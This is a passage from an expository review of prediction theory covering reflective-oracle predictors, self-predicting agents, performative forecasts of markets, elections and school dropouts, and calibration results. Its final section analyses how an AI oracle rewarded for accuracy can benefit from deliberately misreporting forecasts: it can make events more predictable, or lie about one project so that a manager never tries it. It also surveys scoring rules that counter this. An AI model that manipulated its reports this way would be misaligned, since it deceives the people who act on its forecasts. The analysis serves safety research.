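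To prove this, Kusum compares the predictor with a rival that copies its forecasts but moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest limit. The rival is in the predictor's class, so its total advantage is bounded. If the forecasts kept straying outside the range, the rival would gain too much. More precisely, if *d* is the distance from a forecast to the permitted range, the expected sum of *d*² over all rounds is at most

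(*L* + *C*)(ln 2)/2,

where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and *C* is a constant. If *L* + *C* is 100, the sum is at most about 35, so the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 3,500. This bound grows in proportion to *L*, while the one that Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved for the ordinary predictor grows exponentially.

The limits can also both equal a value between 0 and 1, as when every tenth term is 1 with probability 0.3 and the rest are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the ordinary predictor learns random patterns of this kind. Kusum shows that the version with a reflective oracle learns them, but the original question remains open.

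### Calibration without aiming for it

The same method of comparison shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including those that no program could generate. Let *w*(*p*) be a weight function between 0 and 1 that a program can calculate from approximations of *p*. Such a function is continuous, so the restriction is much the same as the one on smooth tests and on traders in a logical inductor. Let *W* be the total weight over the rounds so far, and let *S* be the total of the weighted errors *w*(*p*)(*y* − *p*). Kusum proves that *S*/*W* converges to zero whenever *W* grows without limit.

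The rival this time makes small bets against the forecasts. It multiplies the predictor's probability for each possible outcome *y* by

1 + *c* · *w*(*p*)(*y* − *p*),

where *c* is a small number. The two new probabilities still add up to 1. Using ln(1 + *v*) ≥ *v* − *v*² for small *v*, we find that the rival's total log loss is lower than the predictor's by at least *cS* − *c*²*W*. But the rival is in the class, so its advantage can't exceed some constant *A*. For positive *c*, this gives

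*S*/*W* ≤ *A*/(*cW*) + *c*.

As *W* grows, the right side falls towards *c*, which can be as small as we like. A negative *c* gives the corresponding lower bound. This proof doesn't work for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, because no program in its class could obtain the forecasts and build the rival.

Dawid's rule shows how weak the guarantee can be. An environment that follows the rule exactly must compare real numbers perfectly, so it may not belong to the predictor's class. The theorem still applies and implies that the forecasts converge to one half. But every forecast still differs from the outcome by about one half, as with K29.

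Unlike K29, the reflective predictor gets calibration as a by-product of averaging hypotheses, and it learns any pattern in its class. But K29 runs on an ordinary computer and has a known error rate. Kusum's proof gives no such rate because *A* depends on *c*.

Kusum also compares the result with logical induction, where the average error is guaranteed to converge only if truth values arrive promptly. The reflective predictor always meets this condition because it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. It also allows an environment with the same powers as itself, whereas a logical inductor has to exclude fast traders. However, it requires an uncomputable oracle.

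In a separate theorem, Kusum constructs a version of the predictor whose forecasts a program could use to calculate every other forecaster in the class. This version stores the other forecasters' forecasts in its own predictions after the records 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. A sequence can begin with at most one of these records, so the change affects at most one forecast on any sequence. It is still not known whether a program could also calculate the other forecasters from the original mixture's forecasts.

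### Agents that predict their own actions

The players in these games predict everyone else but treat their own next move as a free choice. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents *decoupled*. They propose agents that instead assign probabilities to whole universes, where a universe describes both what the agent will observe and what it will do. The agent updates its beliefs after each observation and after each of its own actions.

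Self-AIXI, an earlier agent of this kind, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and uses those predictions to pick the best present action. Elliot Catt and colleagues, who designed it, showed in 2023 that it approaches AIXI's behaviour if its actual strategy is among those it considers, but they didn't construct a class of strategies that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles. Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it can't learn about others by observing its own behaviour.

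Meulemans and colleagues describe agents in which the two sets of beliefs are connected. This matters when other agents are similar. Suppose an agent in a prisoner's dilemma gives probability *w* to the other player being an exact copy of itself, which will make the same move. Any other opponent cooperates half the time. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

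| Agent's move | Expected payoff | If *w* = 0.2 | If *w* = 0.5 | If *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3*w* + 1.5(1 − *w*) | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Defect | *w* + 3(1 − *w*) | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating looks better if *w* is above about 0.43. This calculation follows *evidential decision theory*, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. *Causal decision theory* counts only the action's effects. The agent's move doesn't cause its copy's move, so a causal reasoner holds the other player's move fixed and always gains by defecting. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, which is why their players reach Nash equilibria, but the oracle is compatible with either theory.

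Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential version. It makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it fits current AI models, which predict sequences of actions and observations using ordinary conditional probabilities. Neither reason shows that a copy's cooperation should count in favour of cooperating, a claim philosophers have disputed since the 1970s.

Meulemans and colleagues make a stronger argument about similarity. A prior that favours short programs also favours universes where two agents run the same code, because a description of such a universe has to include the code only once. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's own strategy always carries some information about its environment, so the agent doesn't need a special assumption that other agents resemble it.

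To compare two actions, the agent must also give each of them a positive probability. If it were certain it would cooperate, its beliefs would not define a prediction for what happens after it defects. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture of universes to give every finite history a positive probability, and call this a *grain of uncertainty*.

The agent also needs a grain of truth, which ordinary Solomonoff prediction can't provide because the resulting agent falls outside the class of universes it considers. Meulemans and colleagues solve this either by extending reflective oracles to whole universes or by using a *reflective universal inductor*, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists. It provides the predictions that agents inside the universe rely on, rather than answers to yes-or-no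 questions about programs.

If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the strategies are best given the actual similarities between the agents. The agents approach this kind only under additional conditions.

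A grain of truth makes an agent's predictions accurate along the history that actually happens. An agent that always cooperates because it believes the other player would mirror a defection never finds out whether this is true. Two agents could therefore cooperate forever because of a false belief about their similarity, and others could miss a chance to cooperate for the same reason.

### One oracle for everyone

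Like Solomonoff's mixture, a reflective oracle can't be run on any computer. Leike and colleagues answer that computers can approximate their version, which is limit-computable. But the guarantees don't carry over to a search that stops at some stage. The candidate oracle it has reached has been checked on only finitely many queries, with each program run for a limited number of steps. A program that runs longer can repeat the search, find out what the candidate will answer, and do the opposite. Any predictor built on the candidate is computable, so Putnam's sequence defeats it.

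The choice of oracle is also partly arbitrary. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. This game has three Nash equilibria (both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with even odds), and each corresponds to a different reflective oracle. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the drivers play, even though they appear to coordinate by reasoning about each other.

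The freedom is even greater for programs that never answer, because any forecast is allowed as a completion. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that for any probability distribution over sequences, some reflective oracle lets a program compute it. Some reflective oracles are therefore not even limit-computable. A "universal" predictor of this kind is universal only relative to the chosen oracle, which determines the class of distributions it covers. Every version of the class contains all the computable distributions, but it is unknown whether the versions share any others.

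This matters more because the agents must all use the same oracle. Suppose one driver's oracle puts both cars on the left and the other driver's oracle puts both on the right. Each oracle is consistent, because it describes drivers who both consult that oracle. But the first driver keeps left, expecting the second to do the same, and the second keeps right, expecting the same of the first, so they don't reach an equilibrium. If they meet repeatedly, they may learn from experience, but the theorems no longer guarantee it, because a strategy that depends on one oracle may be outside the class associated with the other.

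Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They find it more reasonable for an agent that models itself, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about its own actions and about the rest of the world. They also suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might apply to members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The common-culture case seems plausible for the drivers, who rely on a convention about which side to use. But a reflective oracle has to answer every query that any program could make about any other, far more than the few familiar situations a convention settles.

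## Public forecasts of elections and markets

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people act on a forecast and can make it false. For example, if a ministry announces that wheat will be expensive next year, farmers may plant more wheat and drive the price down. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question of whether such forecasts are possible from Morgenstern to current machine learning research.

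Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train to Dover. Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. A forecaster who tries to allow for the public's reaction seems to face the same regress, because the public will also react to the corrected forecast.

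Morgenstern was also pessimistic because he thought economic samples were too small and too varied for statistical induction, according to *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), a blog article. This problem affects secret forecasts as much as published ones.

### A correct forecast of the price of wheat

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for markets, and Herbert Simon for elections, that the regress doesn't rule out a correct public forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani describe a market by the equation *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published price forecast, *p* is the resulting price, and *R* is a reaction function for prices instead of probabilities. If *R* is continuous and its values stay within fixed limits, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, which is a correct forecast.

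For example, suppose the price of a bushel of wheat will be 12 − 0.5*E* dollars, where *E* is the price that farmers expect when they plant. Without a forecast, they expect last year's price of $6, so the price will be $9. A ministry that keeps its forecast secret should therefore predict $9. If it publishes $9 and the farmers believe it, the price will be $7.50. But if it publishes $8, the price will be $8.

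The ministry could also find this number by correcting its forecast repeatedly. If it starts from $9, its corrected forecasts are $7.50, $8.25, $7.88 and so on, approaching $8. The philosopher Roger Buck thought a public forecast could be correct only if such corrections converged. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that Buck had misunderstood their theorem.

Suppose the market reacts more strongly, so that the price is 20 − 1.5*E*, or zero if that is negative. The correct forecast is still $8. But if the ministry starts at $9 and keeps replacing its forecast with the price that resulted, its next forecasts are $6.50, $10.25, $4.63 and $13.06, and they eventually alternate between $0 and $20 forever. A ministry that knows the formula can instead solve for $8 directly.

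So the ministry has to know *R*. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this requires knowing every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose farmers in the first wheat market give equal weight to the forecast and to last year's price of $6. The correct forecast is then $8.40, and if the ministry publishes $8, the price will be $8.50. Palacio-Vera adds that people value markets partly because markets work without any authority having to collect all this information.

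Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Even for a forecaster who knows everything, it therefore seems too optimistic to conclude, as Grunberg and Modigliani did, that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those of getting a private forecast right.

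### An election with a numerical reaction

Simon applied the fixed-point argument to election polls. Suppose that candidate A would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast gives A a share of *P* percent, A's actual share becomes

52 + *k*(*P* − 50),

within the limits of 0 and 100. A positive *k* is a *bandwagon effect*, which means that voters move towards the candidate who is ahead. A negative *k* is an *underdog effect*, which means that they move towards the candidate who is behind. Setting the result equal to *P* gives a correct forecast of 50 + 2/(1 − *k*).

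| Reaction | *k* | Result if the forecast is 52% | Correct public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong underdog effect | −1.5 | 49% | 50.8% |
| Mild underdog effect | −0.5 | 51% | 51.3% |
| None | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| Mild bandwagon effect | 0.5 | 53% | 54% |
| Strong bandwagon effect | 0.9 | 53.8% | 70% |

In the first row, A loses if the forecaster publishes the forecast that would have been correct had it stayed secret. If the forecaster publishes 50.8% instead, the forecast comes true and A wins. In the last row, publishing the only correct forecast turns a narrow win into a landslide. Other forecasts there are nearly correct, since publishing 60% gives a result of 61%. A strong bandwagon effect therefore lets a forecaster change the result greatly while staying within a point or two of the actual result.

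The size of *k* depends on how voters react. In a survey experiment on a national sample of American citizens, Besco (2016) found a bandwagon effect even among partisans, who were less likely to support a candidate who was substantially behind in the polls. Partisans who often talked about their vote with others were especially sensitive.

But underdog effects also occur. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute bandwagon shifts to rules of thumb and underdog shifts to concern for fairness, and note that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is. A forecaster needs the net effect. If each point of forecast lead attracts 0.4% of voters and repels 0.3%, *k* is only 0.1 and the correct forecast is 52.2%. An experiment that detects one of the effects doesn't measure the net effect, which may also change from one election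 to the next.

The reaction may also jump at 50%, as Scriven suggested. Suppose some of A's supporters stay home whenever a forecast puts A above 50%, so A gets 49% then and 52% otherwise. No forecast is correct in this case, and Simon's theorem doesn't apply.

### Can a theorem about continuous curves apply to votes?

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert later objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables. Brouwer's theorem applies to quantities that can take every value in a range, but an election result is a whole number of votes. The cosmologist John Barrow raised the same objection in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Barrow wanted to explain why Simon's result seemed to contradict theorems by Karl Popper and Donald MacKay that rule out predictions of this kind.

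The objection holds for Holmes, who must choose one of two stations, but it is much weaker for an electorate. Suppose a million people vote and the forecast is a whole number of votes for A. A forecast of zero can't be too high, and a forecast of a million can't be too low. So if we raise the forecast one vote at a time, we must reach either a forecast that is exactly right or two neighbouring forecasts, the lower too low and the higher too high.

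Suppose also that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than ten votes. The error then changes by at most eleven votes between the two neighbours, so one of them is wrong by at most five votes, which is negligible for a pollster. But in the election with a jump at 50%, one extra vote in the forecast changes the result by 30,000 votes, and the best forecast is wrong by about 10,000. The error therefore depends far more on the size of the jumps than on votes being whole numbers.

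Aubert also objected that mathematics alone can't establish facts about society, not even facts about what is possible. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* similarly concludes that Simon's proof depends mainly on a sociological claim, and it criticizes the habit of treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a strange irregularity. The point about Simon's proof seems correct, because the theorem doesn't establish whether voters react continuously. But a theorem with a plausible condition is enough to refute the conclusion of Morgenstern's regress, that a correct public forecast is impossible in principle.

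Aubert also objected that the proof is redundant, since everyone knows that published election forecasts sometimes come true. But those forecasts could have succeeded because few voters reacted to them, and the theorem also covers elections in which nearly everyone reacts. Simon was still writing about the subject fifteen years after the first criticisms, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The best defence of his argument is probably that a smooth curve approximates a large population well enough for the purpose, which is how scientists justify such curves whenever they use them.

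### Hermits and trackers

Palacio-Vera replaces the single reaction function with many people who each choose between two actions. *Hermits* do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road when they expect a traffic jam. *Trackers* do what they expect most others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money when they expect a bank run. Each person switches actions when the share of others choosing a given action reaches that person's threshold.

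In this model, yes-or-no choices can add up to a nearly continuous reaction. Suppose drivers are hermits whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A driver with a threshold of 70% takes the road only if they expect fewer than 70% of drivers to be there. If everyone believes a forecast of 30%, the 70% of drivers with thresholds above 30% take the road. In general, a forecast of *P*% puts (100 − *P*)% of drivers on the road, so the correct forecast is 50%. If every driver had a threshold of 50%, the reaction would instead be Dawid's rule, in which everyone takes the road if the forecast is below 50% and nobody does otherwise.

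With trackers, by contrast, evenly spread thresholds make every forecast come true, as long as everyone believes it. If depositors all believe a forecast that 30% will withdraw, those with thresholds below 30% withdraw, and they make up 30% of the total. A forecast of 80% would likewise lead 80% to withdraw.

In Palacio-Vera's model, people also revise their expectations when these turn out to be wrong. If there are enough hermits, these revisions lead to a stable outcome, and forecasters can publish a correct forecast without knowing how many people believe them. For example, once drivers have learned from experience to expect 50% on the road, a forecast of 50% doesn't change anyone's mind, whether or not they trust it. This improves on Grunberg and Modigliani's result, which required the forecaster to know how much people believed the forecast.

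If nearly everyone is a tracker, a trusted forecaster can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private forecast is possible, so the obstacle is credibility. Palacio-Vera adds that forecasters who knew exactly how much people would believe them could publish a forecast they knew to be false and privately predict the true result.

### Stable and optimal predictors

The 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning as *performative prediction*. Here a predictor is a rule that turns facts about a person, such as age and smoking history, into a forecast, such as the risk of heart disease. Doctors and patients act on the forecast, so a different predictor produces different data.

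This gives two ways to compare predictors. A predictor is *performatively stable* if no alternative in a chosen class has a lower loss on the data that the predictor itself causes. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative in that class would have a lower loss on the data that the alternative would cause.

For example, suppose a school publishes the probability *p* that a student will drop out, and a high forecast discourages the student. Let the true probability be

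*g*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*.

If the school forecasts 40%, then 40% of students drop out, so 40% is the fixed point. The forecast is stable because no other single number has a lower squared loss on those data. Its loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the school published 0% instead, only 20% of students would drop out, and the loss would be 0.2. The optimal forecast is therefore 0%, although it understates the risk by 20 percentage points.

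The school would not discover this from its records. Anyone who tested a forecast of 0% on the students who had received a forecast of 40% would calculate a loss of 0.4 and reject the 0% forecast. Only a school that published the lower forecast would see the lower loss.

Neither definition necessarily describes the forecast the school should want. Suppose that students with high forecasts receive extra help, so that *g*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. The fixed point is 40% again. A forecast of 100% would help students most, by cutting the dropout rate to 10%. It would also be the least accurate forecast the school could publish, with a squared loss of 0.9, because it would be wrong about nine students in ten. Perdomo notes that the loss can measure goals other than accuracy, such as the outcome itself.

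### Learning a calibrated forecast by publishing it

A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function can only learn about it by publishing forecasts and seeing what happens. Perdomo's theorem shows that this is enough for calibration, and that it works for any reaction function, including one with jumps. The procedure is as follows:

1. For *n* rounds, run a defensive forecasting method such as K29. In each round, use its current rule to publish a forecast for one person, then record the outcome.
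2. Save the rule from each round.
3. For every new person, pick one of the *n* saved rules at random and publish the forecast it gives.

The theorem judges the result with a collection *C* of tests. Each test *c* assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of a person's features *x* and a forecast *p*. One test might look only at young smokers whose forecasts are close to 30%, for example. A predictor that does well on a whole collection of such tests is *multicalibrated*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the final predictor satisfies

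|E[*c*(*x*, *p*)(*y* − *p*)]| ≤ *r*(*n*)/*n* + 4√((ln |*C*| + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*)

for every test in *C*. Here E is the average over new people and their reactions, |*C*| is the number of tests, and *r*(*n*) is the largest total error that the forecasting method allows on any test after *n* rounds. For K29, *r*(*n*) is at most √(*n*|*C*|) if the tests are continuous in the forecast.

With ten tests and *δ* = 5%, the right side is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million. It shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary machine learning, where predictions don't affect the data. The calculation is quick enough to be practical because each new forecast requires only one saved rule.

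The proof has two parts. First, K29 limits its total error in the training rounds even against an adversary that sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A public with a fixed reaction function is a special case, usually a much less hostile one. Second, the final predictor reuses the rules from those rounds, and people react to each published number as they did before. Its expected error is therefore close to the average training error, and the square-root term accounts for differences due to chance.

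Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had to assume that people react continuously to a forecast. Perdomo instead requires the tests used to judge the forecast to be continuous. This is a much better assumption because a forecaster can choose the tests but not how the public behaves.

The difference matters in practice because institutions often act on thresholds. In Perdomo's example, drawn from earlier work with colleagues on Wisconsin public schools, counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed number. Two students with almost the same forecast can then be treated differently, so the reaction function may jump at that number. Earlier methods for finding stable predictors don't cover such a school, because they generally assumed that small changes in the forecast have small effects.

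A calibrated predictor is also stable against an alternative rule *h* if it passes tests based on *h* and on *p*. The alternative then can't do noticeably better on the same data. For example, with a suitable kernel, K29's squared loss stays close to that of the best constant forecast.

The theorem makes assumptions that election forecasters can't meet. The people must be independent samples from an unchanging population, and their reactions must depend only on their features and the published number. If voters learn to distrust the forecaster, the saved rules are out of date. The theorem also requires many rounds. A school system can issue 10,000 forecasts in a year, but a country may elect a president only once every four years.

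### A reaction with a jump of two percentage points

Perdomo uses a simple reaction function to show how little calibration may be worth. There are no features, and the event has probability

*g*(*p*) = *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most 0.5, and *g*(*p*) = *p* − 0.01 if *p* is above 0.5.

Every forecast is off by exactly 0.01, but the forecaster can make the average error zero by tossing a fair coin each time to choose between publishing 0.5 and a slightly higher number, 0.5 + *α*. After a forecast of 0.5, the event has probability 0.51, so the forecast is too low by 0.01. After a forecast of 0.5 + *α*, the event has probability 0.49 + *α*, so the forecast is too high by 0.01.

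For a test with weight *c*(*p*), the expected weighted error is

(0.01/2) × (*c*(0.5) − *c*(0.5 + *α*)).

If *c* is continuous, the two weights become equal as *α* shrinks, so the mixture passes every continuous test as closely as we like.

Randomizing works here even though the public sees which number the forecaster has drawn. It makes the forecaster commit the two opposite errors equally often, so they cancel in any continuous test, as they did for the forecaster who alternated around 50% under Dawid's rule. In the exact calibration test, by contrast, a rainmaker who sees the draw can defeat any randomizing forecaster.

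The accuracy of the mixture is terrible. Its squared loss is about 0.25, and other forecasts do much better:

| Forecast | Probability of the event | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.1925 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.1925 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A forecaster who always says 0 or always says 1 has a loss of only 0.01. The calibrated forecaster's loss is 25 times as high, and no fixed forecast has a noticeably higher loss. Calibration removes an average error of one percentage point but makes the event almost as unpredictable as a coin toss.

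An outside observer would have no reason to suspect this. The event happens about half the time, the forecast is about one half, and no other forecast would have done noticeably better on the recorded outcomes. The data look as though they came from a random process that the forecaster understands perfectly and doesn't influence.

Continuous tests also push the forecaster toward the jump at 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every forecast above it is too high, so errors can cancel only among forecasts close to the jump. To keep passing, a method such as K29 must therefore end up making nearly all its forecasts there.

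The election with a jump at 50% has a similar solution. The forecaster publishes 50% one third of the time and a number just above 50% two thirds of the time. A's share is 52% after the first forecast and 49% after the second, so it averages 50%, as forecast. But each forecast is wrong by one or two points, and because an election happens only once, these errors can't average out. The forecast also doesn't tell voters who will win, since it always shows a tie or close to one.

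To find the better forecasts in Perdomo's example, a forecaster has to know how the public would react to forecasts far from one half, and correcting past errors doesn't reveal this. In 2023, Kim and Perdomo instead learned a model of the reactions. This approach leads to optimal predictors when the outcome is yes or no and the forecaster chooses among finitely many decisions.

In this example, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same squared loss, so even a forecaster with a complete model can't choose between them on accuracy alone. The newspaper forecasting a bank run has the same problem.

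## An AI oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts

AI systems now probably forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The organization behind ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, concluded this in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In October 2025 the humans were still ahead, with an average squared loss of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

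Bots have also improved in contests against the public. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, describes the Metaculus Cup as its most popular tournament for humans. Bots can enter but can't win prizes. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists one bot in about the top 6% of the summer 2025 Cup and another in about the top 3% of the spring 2026 Cup.

These contests hardly test what happens when a forecast affects events. In its spring 2026 contest, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, which a bot's answer has almost no influence on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that a model influences outcomes whenever its predictions concern people, which seems too strong for questions like this one. But the influence could be large if many people acted on one trusted system's forecasts. In medicine, for example, doctors may withhold treatment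 because a model gives a patient a poor chance of recovery, and the patient's decline then makes the model look accurate.

In AI safety, an *AI oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. (It is unrelated to the reflective oracles that programs consult.) Some researchers have proposed oracles as a safer design than AI systems that pursue goals in the world. However, an oracle rewarded for accuracy can increase its reward either by predicting events better or by making them easier to predict.

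### Why accuracy stops rewarding honesty

The school that publishes dropout forecasts has this problem. With *g*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, the only correct forecast was 40%, but a forecast of 0% had a lower loss. To see why, we can substitute *g*(*p*) for the true probability in the formula for expected squared loss:

(*p* − *g*(*p*))² + *g*(*p*)(1 − *g*(*p*)) = 0.2 + 0.1*p*.

The loss rises steadily with the forecast. Compared with an honest forecast of 40%, a forecast of 0% worsens the first term by 0.04, but it also makes dropping out rarer and therefore more predictable, which improves the second term by 0.08.

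The size of the distortion depends on how strongly people react. Suppose the correct forecast stays at 40% and the slope of *g* varies.

| Slope of *g* | Report with the lowest expected squared loss | Probability it produces | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 36.7% | 39.3% | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 32% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 8% | 8 |

The error shrinks again in the last row because the forecast has become largely self-fulfilling. An oracle that reports 0% there is nearly right, but only because its report has prevented most of the dropouts.

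Oesterheld and colleagues show that every proper scoring rule has this flaw. For a yes-or-no event, let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest forecast *p*. For any strictly proper rule, meaning one for which honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence, *G* is a convex curve, which bends upwards like a bowl. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score of forecasting *p* is

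*G*(*p*) + *G*′(*p*)(*q* − *p*).

This is the height at *q* of the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. When *q* is fixed, the highest such line is the one that touches the curve at *q* itself, so honesty gives the best score. But if *q* = *g*(*p*), changing the forecast changes both the line and the point at which we read its height. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

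*p* − *g*(*p*) = *g*′(*p*) · *G*′(*p*)/*G*″(*p*).

The left side is the error. On the right, *g*′ measures the forecast's influence, *G*′ the benefit of a change in the event's probability, and *G*″ the penalty for misreporting. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the curve *G* is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if we draw a smooth reaction function at random, there is zero probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

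They also prove that no scoring rule can rule out the problem. In an environment where the true probability always equals the forecast, the oracle scores *G*(*p*) for forecasting *p*. Because *G* is strictly convex, for any forecast *p*\* between 0 and 1 there is another forecast *p*′ that scores higher. Suppose the environment instead moves the true probability slightly from the forecast toward *p*\*. Then *p*\* is the only correct forecast, but if the shift is small enough, *p*′ still scores higher.

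### How large the errors can be

For squared loss, *G*′/*G*″ equals *p* − ½, so the error is at most half the slope of *g*. Even a weak influence can matter. If the slope is 0.2 and the correct forecast is 12.5%, the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting 0%, although the event then has probability 10%.

Log loss leads to smaller errors than squared loss because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The error is at most about 0.22 times the slope. In the school example, the best report under log loss is 17.6%, which produces a dropout rate of 28.8%. This error of about 11 points is the largest possible for that slope, compared with 20 points under squared loss. If the slope is always below some *L* < 1, the distance from the report to the only fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − *L*.

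Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using squared loss and 1,000 random linear reaction functions. They dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the rest, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the error from overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was farther from equal probabilities for all five outcomes. These results depend on how the researchers generated the reactions, so they can't be used to estimate errors for real elections or markets. But they show that large errors can occur without a carefully designed environment.

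### Repairing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no events, the error formula suggests reducing the error by choosing a scoring rule that makes *G*′/*G*″ small everywhere. If *G*′(*p*) = e^(*Kp*), this ratio is always 1/*K*, so the error is at most the slope of *g* divided by *K*. With *K* = 50, the oracle in the school example reports 42%, and 41% of students drop out.

This rule penalizes errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A small misreport reduces the expected reward in proportion to *G*″, which grows exponentially with *p*. With *K* = 50, the same small mistake loses about 4,000 times as much reward when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained with this rule might therefore become very accurate near two thirds and remain poor near one half. Reducing the permitted error from one percentage point to a tenth of a point raises the ratio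 to more than 10³⁶. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this exponential imbalance, so the fix seems useful only when the forecast's influence is weak or the permitted error is fairly large.

With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, rather than lying on a line as they do for two, so *G* becomes a surface with contour lines. In the proof, moving the forecast along a contour moves the true probabilities uphill, where scores are higher. The misreport lowers the score only slightly because the contour is nearly straight, and the uphill movement raises it by more.

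When the influence is weak, the proof's lower bound on the error is only about 1.3% of the influence, measured as the greatest change in the true probabilities per unit change in the forecast. The theorem therefore leaves room for a rule that does much better than squared loss, though not for a perfect one.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, takes a different approach, adding audits to the model and constructing a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation. Another solution, from Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, is to stop rewarding the oracle for making events predictable. They estimate how much of the loss comes from unpredictability and subtract it. If two students receive the same forecast *p* and their outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ are independent,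 the squared-loss version of their penalty reduces to

(*y*₁ − *p*)(*y*₂ − *p*).

Its expected value is (*g*(*p*) − *p*)², the squared error alone. For the school, this is 0.04 at a forecast of 0% and zero at 40%, so the oracle now does best by reporting the correct forecast, 40%.

This is more attractive than the exponential rule because it gives exact honesty whenever a correct forecast exists. It also works for more than two possible outcomes, which doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because that theorem covers only rules that score one outcome at a time. But it requires at least two separate outcomes that follow the same forecast, so it can be used for a school but not for a presidential election.

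### A forecast for each possible decision

If a forecast affects events only through someone's decision, the oracle can instead predict what would happen under each decision. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave is above one half. Distancing prevents a wave that would otherwise come, so this is Dawid's rule again and no forecast is correct. But the oracle can correctly predict that a wave will come without distancing and that none will come with it, and both predictions remain true when the government reacts to them.

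But the oracle can still influence which decision the government makes. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described the problem in 2010. Suppose project A would succeed with probability 50% and project B with probability 25%, and a manager picks whichever has the better forecast. If the oracle is honest, the manager chooses A and the oracle's expected squared loss is 0.25. If the oracle instead gives A a 20% chance and B its true 25%, the manager chooses B, the expected loss falls to about 0.19, and the lie goes undetected because A is never tried.

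Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, when the decision may depend on the forecasts in any way. One alternative is to reward the oracle based on how good the result is for the manager, so that it has no reason to steer the manager away from the better project. But Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this requires writing down what the manager values, which is often difficult. It also gives the oracle a goal in the world, which the oracle design was supposed to avoid.

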